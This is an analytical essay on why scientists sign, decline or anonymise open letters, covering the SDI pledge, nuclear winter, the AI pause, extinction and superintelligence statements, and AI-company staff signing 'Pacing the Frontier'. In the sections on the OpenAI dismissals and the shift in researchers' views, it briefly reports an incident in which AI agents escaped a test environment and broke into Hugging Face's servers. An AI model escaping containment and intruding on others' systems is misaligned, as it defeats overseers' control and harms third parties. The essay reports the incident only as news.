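In the poll, 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction, close to the 57% of professors in leading departments who signed the pledge. The groups differed because the society also had members in industry and government, but if fear had kept many professors from signing, the pledge should have fallen well short of the poll. Mathematicians showed a similar pattern when about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on a set of resolutions and 57% backed one refusing to support SDI, according to Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*.

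The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the pledge. Most physicists wanted basic research on SDI to continue, yet thousands of scientists had promised not to do any. Some signatories may have been content for others to do it. Others may have signed to register their opposition and accepted the boycott because it was part of the text.

Peer pressure may also have increased the number of signatures, since a missing name is conspicuous in a department where three-quarters of the professors have signed. Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer, doubted SDI but opposed the boycott. In his essay for The Scientist, *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that informal pressure from colleagues was harming intellectual life on campus.

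Supporters of SDI seem to have been much quieter than its opponents. The Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World had about 90 signatories, half of them physicists, when it told a Senate subcommittee that thousands of scientists agreed with it. The claim was plausible. The American Physical Society had more than 30,000 members, and if 29% of them considered SDI a step in the right direction, that would be around 9,000 people. Opponents outnumbered supporters by less than two to one in the poll, but by about 70 to one in signatures, since 6,500 people had signed the pledge.

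Fear of colleagues is only one possible reason for this silence. The government was already funding SDI, so supporters had less need to campaign. Joseph Ballantyne, a Cornell vice-president, thought nobody had started a counter-petition partly because scientists who wanted to do SDI research faced no real threat. John Kogut, one of the Illinois organisers, said the scientific case against SDI was so strong that few physicists would want to defend the programme publicly, even if they wanted the money.

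Polls of the National Academy of Sciences are less reliable. The retired physicist William Shurcliff (1986) wrote to all 1,505 members living in the US, telling them that he considered SDI "doomed to failure". Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it. Supporters had little reason to help him, so the ratio probably overstates the opposition. Even if everyone who ignored the letter supported SDI, 31% of the members opposed it.

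Academy members had also opposed SDI publicly. *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that more than 700 of them signed an appeal against space weapons in May 1985. That is more people than later told Shurcliff they opposed SDI. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, refused to sign. He told Physics Today that it would be dishonest to use his credentials to take a position on "a research program I haven't studied".

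There is little sign, then, that many professors opposed SDI but were afraid to say so publicly. Fear is a more plausible reason for laboratory employees not to have signed, since they could have lost their jobs by keeping the pledge. But no poll compared their private views with their signatures.

### Doubts about nuclear winter

In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a paper in *Science* on what they called nuclear winter. They calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to severely cool much of the Northern Hemisphere. Opponents of the arms race publicised the warning widely. Critics later claimed that many scientists had thought the work was poor but kept quiet because they sympathised with its political message.

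Much of the support for this claim comes from a 1986 article in *The National Interest* by Russell Seitz, a prominent critic of the theory. He collected dismissive remarks by eminent scientists, including the physicist Freeman Dyson. By Seitz's account, Dyson thought the science was terrible but did not want people to accuse him of favouring nuclear war. That would be self-censorship, but Seitz was an opponent who chose which of other people's conversations to report.

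Dyson's own writing partly confirms the story. In his 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions*, he wrote that as a scientist he considered the theory sloppy, while as a human being he hoped it was right. He felt the conflict that Seitz described, but he published his doubts within five years of the original paper.

Other scientists criticised the theory sooner. Teller questioned it in *Nature* in 1984, and the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel attacked the quality of the research in the same journal in 1986. That year Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the cooling would be much milder than Sagan's group had suggested. Schneider was a well-known advocate of action on climate change, so the forecast's critics were not all hawks.

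Nobody polled atmospheric scientists anonymously at the time, so we don't know how many had doubts they kept to themselves. Many were unsure of the nuclear winter result because it depended on how much smoke the fires would produce and how long it would stay in the air. A scientist who said nothing in 1984 may have been afraid of helping the wrong side, or may have been waiting for better models.

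## Reasons for refusing other than fear

The physicist Arno Penzias said openly that he wouldn't sign the 1985 appeal against space weapons because he had not studied the research. Scientists can share a letter's concern and still decline for reasons like this, which they would give to anyone who asked. Some of these reasons are objections to the particular letter, and others to signing letters at all.

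### Objections to the letter

A scientist may agree with most of a letter but object to one clause, and this is more likely when the letter is long. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for measures including a six-month halt to training, a government moratorium if the halt didn't happen quickly, audited safety protocols, watermarking and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Suppose a letter makes ten claims and a sympathetic scientist has an independent 95% chance of accepting each one. She then has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of accepting all ten. Most signatories don't insist on complete agreement, but a scientist who does will turn down many letters whose main point she supports.

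Organisers can't always predict which clause people will object to. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "never". Ball objected to the condition because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

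Other scientists share the concern but doubt that the proposed solution would work. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN (2023) that he hadn't signed the pause letter "because if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". He gave a Toronto audience a similar explanation in 2024, according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He agreed that AI was moving too fast but didn't think slowing it down would solve the problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also thought a pause would fail without China. He feared that a long one could be harmful because chips would keep improving in the meantime, so far more people would be able to build dangerous systems by the end.

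People may also distrust the organisers or the other signatories. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the May 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker also objected that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. A clearer case of distrust would be a researcher who agreed with all of the 2025 statement but didn't want her name on the same list as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

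### Objections to signing

Some scholars sign only when they have relevant expertise. The law professor Steven Lubet writes in *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (The Faculty Lounge, 2019) that he signs only statements within his academic fields, mainly legal ethics and advocacy.

Others have a rule against signing. In 2019 the philosopher Agnes Callard declined to sign a petition against deplatforming philosophers for their views on sex and gender. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Philosopher* (2019), she did not disagree with its premise, but she signs no petitions at all. John Ioannidis has a narrower rule. In *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020), he disclosed that he had signed letters on ethical issues but declined those presented as settling scientific questions.

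Some scientists think their job is to inform people, not to campaign. The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished four roles for scientists in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A pure scientist does research without regard to its use, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, while an honest broker sets out a range of options and lets others choose. A climate scientist who sees herself as a science arbiter could tell a parliament how much carbon dioxide a power station emits but refuse to sign a letter calling for its closure. She might still sign a letter that only stated facts.

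Scientists may also doubt that letters achieve anything, as Edward Teller did when he declined to circulate Szilard's petition. The roboticist Alan Winfield told Struckman and Kupiec that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference", but he signed the pause letter because he hoped it would draw regulators' attention to the risks. A scientist who had the same doubt and no such hope would have had little reason to sign.

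Finally, many people don't sign because nobody asked them, which is not a refusal at all.

Most of these reasons came up in 2025, when campaigners privately sent AI safety researchers a statement in favour of banning superintelligence. Some who said they agreed with it still declined to sign because they disliked an ambiguous word, wanted to add a concern of their own, felt they weren't experts, or thought policy was outside their role. Others didn't want the exposure. The campaigners didn't say how many people gave each reason.

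### How to tell these reasons from fear

A scientist's own explanation for refusing to sign is weak evidence of the real reason, because telling an organiser that a sentence is clumsy is easier than admitting to fear of one's employer. Timur Kuran's account of knowledge falsification predicts that some people will invent respectable reasons. A scientist's behaviour in other situations is better evidence.

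| Reason for not signing | Evidence that would favour it over fear |
| --- | --- |
| Disagrees with one clause | Signs by name once the organisers change the clause |
| Doubts the remedy | Publicly voices the same worry, or signs a statement that proposes no remedy |
| Distrusts the organisers or signatories | Signs a similar text from another group |
| Lacks expertise | Signs controversial letters within their own field but none outside it |
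| Signs nothing | Also turns down letters that carry no risk |
| Prefers to inform | Testifies publicly about the facts but endorses no policy |
| Doubts that letters work | Campaigns openly in other ways |
| Never received a request | Does not appear in the organisers' records, and signs when asked |

Organisers can test whether a scientist is refusing out of fear by offering to withhold her name. A frightened scientist should then be more willing to sign, but the offer does nothing for people who object to the text or doubt that letters work. A frightened scientist may also sign if enough colleagues do. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, reports in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that an employee of one leading company would have signed the 2025 statement but for fear of the professional consequences. He invited company employees who were worried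 about signing to email him the words "I'll sign this if N others from my company do", with a number of their choice in place of N. This offer is a weaker test of fear, since someone who thinks short lists are useless might also accept it.

Hinton passes the test for doubting the remedy, since he was publicly warning about AI when he told CNN why he hadn't signed.

### Three statements about AI

The three best-known public statements on the dangers of AI made different demands and attracted different signatories. The table includes Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

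| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
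| Signatures | 31,810 (August 2026) | More than 350 at launch | 134,015 (August 2026) |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Altman and Amodei | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The totals are a poor measure of expert support because members of the public could add their names to the first and third statements online. The first total is lower than the 50,000 that Struckman and Kupiec reported in 2023, perhaps because the organisers removed names they couldn't verify.

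A scientist who shares a letter's concern may refuse to sign because she thinks the letter will damage the cause. Zvi declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but signed the other two statements. He was at first glad that the pause letter existed, but later decided he was wrong because people had used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI. The extinction statement proposed no policy, so people who thought a pause was unworkable could sign it. Hassabis signed it even though he would have liked another sentence about the benefits of AI.

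The 2025 statement was more demanding than the extinction statement, but its supporters disagreed about what it required. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Tegmark wrote that lawmakers could work out the details once there was political will to act. He had personally offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. He concluded that the extinction statement had united two camps, one that wanted to build superintelligence safely and one that didn't want a race to build it. The executives also had a commercial reason to decline, so their refusal doesn't show what they privately thought.

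Other things besides the wording changed between statements. In the ten weeks between the first two, Hinton left Google. Employees of AI companies had less to fear from signing the extinction statement, because their own chief executives had signed it. By the time of the third, AI had advanced a great deal and some people had probably changed their minds. The clearest evidence that wording mattered is what Hinton, Hassabis and Zvi said about their own decisions.

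Dan Hendrycks told *The New York Times* that the extinction statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders. His Center for AI Safety wanted it to make experts' concern common knowledge. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", when "many people privately would express concerns about these things". As the organiser, he was well placed to hear such concerns, but he was also promoting the statement and gave no figures. The 2022 survey of language researchers doesn't fit his claim very well, because on average they accurately guessed how many of their colleagues thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Private worry also doesn't show that people were afraid to speak. A researcher who feared extinction but opposed a pause had no prominent letter to sign that spring until Hendrycks's group wrote one.

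### What the pause letter's signatories meant

Struckman and Kupiec found that the pause letter's signatories had little in common. They wrote to the first 100 signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They interviewed 21 people, and another 16 answered in writing.

A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about. Many were more concerned about misinformation, job losses, people's emotional attachment to chatbots and the concentration of power in a few companies. The same list included James Koppel, who thought that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI, and Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

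They all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast, and some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "you weigh it up."

The organisers seem to have recognised this. Nine days after the letter appeared, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained what the letter meant, with a disclaimer that the answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

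People sometimes sign statements they don't fully agree with, and sometimes decline to sign statements they do agree with. We can't assume that these cases cancel out, because nobody has interviewed people who declined to sign the pause letter in the way that signers were interviewed.

In *Open letter*, the Dutch computer scientist Heskes complains that organisers can easily manipulate a letter's popularity by wording it more cautiously. His example is a letter against the "uncritical adoption of AI", a position hardly anyone could oppose.

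### Whether a list of names should persuade anyone

Callard argues that a letter is a bad way to persuade people even when its signatories agree with every word. Without the names, a petition is an argument that readers can test and answer. The names add only the number and standing of the people who accept it. The majority may well be right, but its size doesn't explain why, which is what an inquirer wants to know. An inquirer can learn by questioning a single expert, but she writes that facing an arsenal of experts is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad", in a passage quoted by UO Matters' *Why professors shouldn't sign petitions* (2019).

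Lubet replies that people often have to make decisions about things they can't investigate themselves. A voter can't check a climate model, so it helps her to know that more than 90% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. Callard compares philosophers who sign petitions to doctors who use unsound procedures, but Lubet points out that medicine depends heavily on consensus.

Lubet is right that expert agreement is useful evidence, but a list of signatories measures it poorly because it doesn't show how many people disagreed or were never asked to sign. His climate figure is the kind of evidence surveys provide, so his argument supports polling scientists more than it supports open letters.

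Eminent signatories don't solve this problem, as the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians, and the difficulty of introducing satire* (2022), his response to Ioannidis's comparison of the rival COVID-19 lists. Deepti Gurdasani, an epidemiologist who defended the John Snow Memorandum, agreed that scientific letters "should not be judged on the number of signatories". In Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*, she cited the World Health Organization and more than 25 public health bodies that shared the memorandum's view of herd immunity.

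Ioannidis adds that letters can distort the opinion they are supposed to measure. Junior academics depend on senior ones for their careers, so they may sign a letter their supervisor supports to avoid looking defiant. Others may hide unpopular ideas after a letter presents its position as beyond dispute. Signatories also rarely disclose conflicts of interest, although a journal would require them to. He nonetheless calls petitions "a superb advocacy tool" for ethical and social causes.

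Most signatories may be trying to publicize an argument rather than prove it by showing how many people agree with it. When Hardwicke and Ioannidis asked people why they had signed the commentary against statistical significance, 83% said they wanted to draw attention to the argument, while only 31% thought their signatures would make it more convincing.

A list of names can, however, disprove the claim that no serious expert holds a given view. A few signatories are enough, no matter how many people declined. Hassabis signed the extinction statement partly because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that AI posed no risk at all.

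## Staff at AI companies: who signs by name and who signs anonymously

Unlike Hassabis, most people at AI companies don't run their company, and they take a risk when they publicly say something their employer hasn't. Some of them also know things about the most advanced systems that nobody outside knows, so the public loses more when they keep quiet.

### What an employee can lose

AI companies usually have their staff sign confidentiality agreements. An engineer who thinks her company rushed a safety test may be unable to describe the test without breaking her agreement, and readers tend to discount a warning that has no details. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when the critic reveals no secrets.

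Staff also receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that becomes theirs ("vests") over several years. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). If Kokotajlo had put the chance of losing the money at only 10%, his expected loss would have been nearly $200,000, compared with $6,000 for the postdoctoral researcher in the earlier example, who feared for her next job.

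Nobody knows how many of Kokotajlo's colleagues signed the agreement and then withheld criticism. We can't infer their opinions from their silence, because they had promised to stay silent whatever they thought.

Equity can discourage employees from signing even when the company makes no threats. If new rules cut the company's value by a tenth, an employee with a $2 million stake would lose $200,000. One name among a thousand hardly changes the odds of such rules passing, but people may still be reluctant to campaign against their own savings.

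Some employees keep quiet out of loyalty. They may not want to embarrass colleagues they like, or may think their company is more careful than its rivals and that criticism would help the rivals. Loyalty can also lead employees to sign. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. With nearly everyone signing, a missing name would have been conspicuous, and the value of everyone's equity depended on the company surviving.

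### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not explain what they had done. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

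The researchers disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

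Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a real confidentiality rule more strictly against people who annoy it. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The colleagues don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure of avoiding it.

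Earlier, in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that her objections were unrelated and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove a firing like this was retaliation.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had all signed their names to a July 2026 public statement asking the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. Nothing in either side's account suggests that OpenAI fired them for signing it, and OpenAI had endorsed the statement.

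### What whistleblower law covers

The US has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Laws for private employees mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government agency. It is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

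California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to employees of AI companies, who would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill, and argues that companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deters current and former staff from coming forward. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed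 an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. It had not reached a vote by late August.

Even this bill would probably do little for someone who wants to sign an open letter. It is meant for employees who disclose a specific danger, such as a researcher who reports a faulty model to a regulator, and a general statement that AI is advancing too fast doesn't disclose one.

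### Three letters that let staff withhold their names

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 withheld their names. The group complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raised safety concerns, and to allow open criticism that didn't reveal trade secrets.

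Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Post (2024). All six anonymous signers were in this group, and four of them still worked at the company. The five OpenAI signers who gave their names had already left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while working at a leading AI company. Thirteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the pattern is what one would expect if current employees feared their employer.

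The second letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", appeared in February 2026 during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk". In the letter, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their own leaders to keep refusing the same demands. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, and they tried to create common knowledge because that strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quoted the letter.

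About half of the letter's signers were unnamed when it had just over 450 signatures, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Almost 400 of the signers worked at Google and the rest at OpenAI, and the organisers had verified that all were current employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the total later approached 900.

The third statement, and the one Korbak, Wang and Balesni signed, is *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. It warns that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not call for a slowdown now.

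| | A Right to Warn | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | June 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Addressed to | AI companies | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | US government |
| Request | Let staff criticise safety practices without retaliation | Refuse the Pentagon's demands | Help develop ways to slow AI if necessary |
| Signers when counted | 13 | About 450 | 1,134 |
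| Unnamed | 6 (46%) | About half | 267 (24%) |

If none of the unnamed signers of the July statement would have signed by name, the offer of anonymity made the list 31% longer. The real effect was probably smaller, since some people who sign anonymously would sign openly if anonymity weren't offered.

### The July signers by employer

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the July list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the list appeared. Each unnamed entry still gives an employer, so readers can count how many people at each company withheld their names. The last column uses a slightly later count of signers and LinkedIn employee counts, which thezvi quotes from Andrew Trask.

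| Employer | Signers | Unnamed | Share unnamed | Signers as a share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | No figure |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% | No figure |

The shares of staff are rough estimates. LinkedIn misses employees without a profile and includes former employees who haven't updated theirs. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which would count someone twice if the name also appeared in her job title. The Google figure is the least reliable, because he divided the number of Google signers by about 10,200 Google DeepMind staff, but those signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, of whom 0.1% signed.

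These figures don't show what share of a company's scientists signed, because the lists and the headcounts both include recruiters and sales staff. Nobody has published how many people saw the statement before signing closed for the day. Senior people seem to have signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

The count of named signers is also slightly too high. It includes several people who gave only a first name or a surname, and an OpenAI employee known online as "roon". He says he signed with his real name and the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler".

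### Whether an employer's approval brings out names

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July statement, while the February letter pressed employers to defy the government. The share of signers who withheld their names fell from about half to 24%, which fits the idea that fewer people hide when their employer agrees with them. A late-2025 letter from Amazon staff also fits this idea. It warned that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet, and more than 1,000 employees signed it anonymously (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*).

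But the February and July letters also differed in which companies' staff signed. Anthropic's employees made up almost half of the July signers but did not sign in February. If the July signers had all come from Google and OpenAI, in February's ratio of about eight to one, and each company's staff had withheld their names at the same rate as they did in July, 33% would have been unnamed. The mix of companies therefore accounts for about 10 of the 26 percentage points between the two letters' shares of unnamed signers.

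Google staff are a closer comparison because they signed both letters in large numbers. Engadget didn't separately report the share of Google signers who were unnamed in February, but the totals put it between about 44%, if all 50 or so OpenAI signers were unnamed, and about 56%, if none were. In July the share was 35%. Google's staff became more willing to give their names even though thezvi, writing the day after publication, mentioned endorsements only from Anthropic and OpenAI.

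The July list allows another test, because everyone on it signed the same text at about the same time. At the two companies that endorsed the text, 22% of signers were unnamed, compared with 35% at Google. That supports the idea that company approval matters. Meta doesn't fit, since only 18% of its signers were unnamed, but it had so few signers that a handful of people could have changed the result.

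Several other things could explain the remaining difference between February and July:

- The February letter opposed the Pentagon while it was threatening an AI company. The July statement asked the government for help. An employee who needs a visa or a security clearance might have been more afraid of the government than of her manager.
- People unaffiliated with any AI company organised the February letter. Altman said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so some staff may have known in advance that it was safe to sign.
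- The Hugging Face break-in became public a week before the July statement, and may have made concern about AI seem more respectable.

It's also unclear how much employers disagreed with the February letter. Engadget reported that Altman told his staff OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic.

Anthropic provides the best evidence that fear of an employer does not fully explain why staff sign anonymously. In June 2026 the company called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July statement by name. Almost a quarter of the Anthropic staff who signed still withheld their names. They had little reason to expect Anthropic to punish them for agreeing with it. They may have wanted to avoid online abuse, hide their politics from future employers, or keep their names off a website.

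An employee's named signature is also weaker evidence of her own views when her employer approves of the statement. If she is ambitious, she might sign because her chief executive has. That pressure can't have been very strong at Anthropic, where about nine in ten employees did not sign.

### A deliberately broad text

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, called the July statement "masterfully worded". He thought it went as far as it could without losing important signatories. He praised its distinction between preparing to slow AI down and actually doing so, and its use of "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown". He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous and approved of the ambiguity.

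Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, went through the statement clause by clause and accused it of "softpedaling". The statement opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares thought this a strange way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

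He also thought that people would interpret "emerging risks" differently. A reader might think of models that sometimes hack other companies, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. Soares wanted the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but expected that many people would not have signed if the statement had included the word "stop". Soares was still glad that the statement existed.

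Mowshowitz and Soares mostly disagree about what a public statement is for. Mowshowitz wanted to show politicians that people across the industry supported preparations, which a broadly worded statement does well. Soares wanted the signatories to tell the public how much danger they believed it was in, but broad wording hides how serious they think the danger is.

The signatories' comments show how much their views varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball, who had objected to the 2025 superintelligence statement, signed this one but said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. Another OpenAI signatory said she was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the many signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200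 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment, so it is unclear how many shared Gao's alarm.

### The named warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 several company researchers gave much blunter warnings under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment stress-testing, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported both warnings in its newsletter that month. Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had signed "A Right to Warn", also spoke out.

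These three had not been hiding their concern, so their speaking out fits a threshold cascade poorly, although it looks like one from outside. In a cascade, people who had kept quiet speak because enough others already have. All three had signed the July statement by name. Nanda had also signed a warning by name two years earlier, when the other current employees who signed it did so anonymously, and Hubinger had been publishing research since 2019 on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Coxon gave up his job, so he had less to lose by criticising Anthropic, however many others had spoken.

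The cascade explanation could still explain how strongly they spoke. A researcher might sign a mild statement in July, see more than 1,000 colleagues do the same, and decide she can now safely say "extinction". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the July statement because it helped "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Nobody has shown that it led Coxon, Hubinger or Nanda to speak more strongly.

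The growth of the July list doesn't look like a cascade either. It had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,324 by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. If each new signer had drawn in several more, the list should have grown faster as it got longer. But the organisers probably collected most of the names before publishing the statement, and a cascade could have happened then without outsiders seeing it.

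New evidence is at least as good an explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June it said its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Someone who thought in January that dangerous AI was many years away had good reason to change her mind by September.

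The same events also made it safer to speak, so their timing can't show whether researchers had become more worried about AI or less afraid to say so. After the break-in, Altman said that the world might have to pace AI development. An OpenAI employee who publicly agreed with him was taking less risk than she would have in June.

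## What the public sees of AI researchers' views on risk

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on its first day, all from company staff. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found 165,226 people who had written AI papers in one online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. Nearly all of them are missing from the best-known lists of worried researchers, and surveys are the main evidence of what they think. The surveys seem at first to contradict each other.

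### Surveys since 2023

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 of those authors, chosen at random, in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5% of those invited finished it, and the analysis covers about 4%. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results describe academics much better than they describe staff at the leading companies.

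The UCL researchers asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%). When asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater.

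A survey from October 2023 is more alarming. The research group AI Impacts asked for forecasts from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. On one question, about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. If nine people say 5% and one says 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%. These answers are now three years old, and the newest systems respondents could have used were of GPT-4's generation.

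In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several critics said the question's framing favoured alarm, and one participant later regretted taking part. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They have a point, since being an expert in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting. But the public wants to know how likely a catastrophe is, and can't learn that from a question about people's greatest worry.

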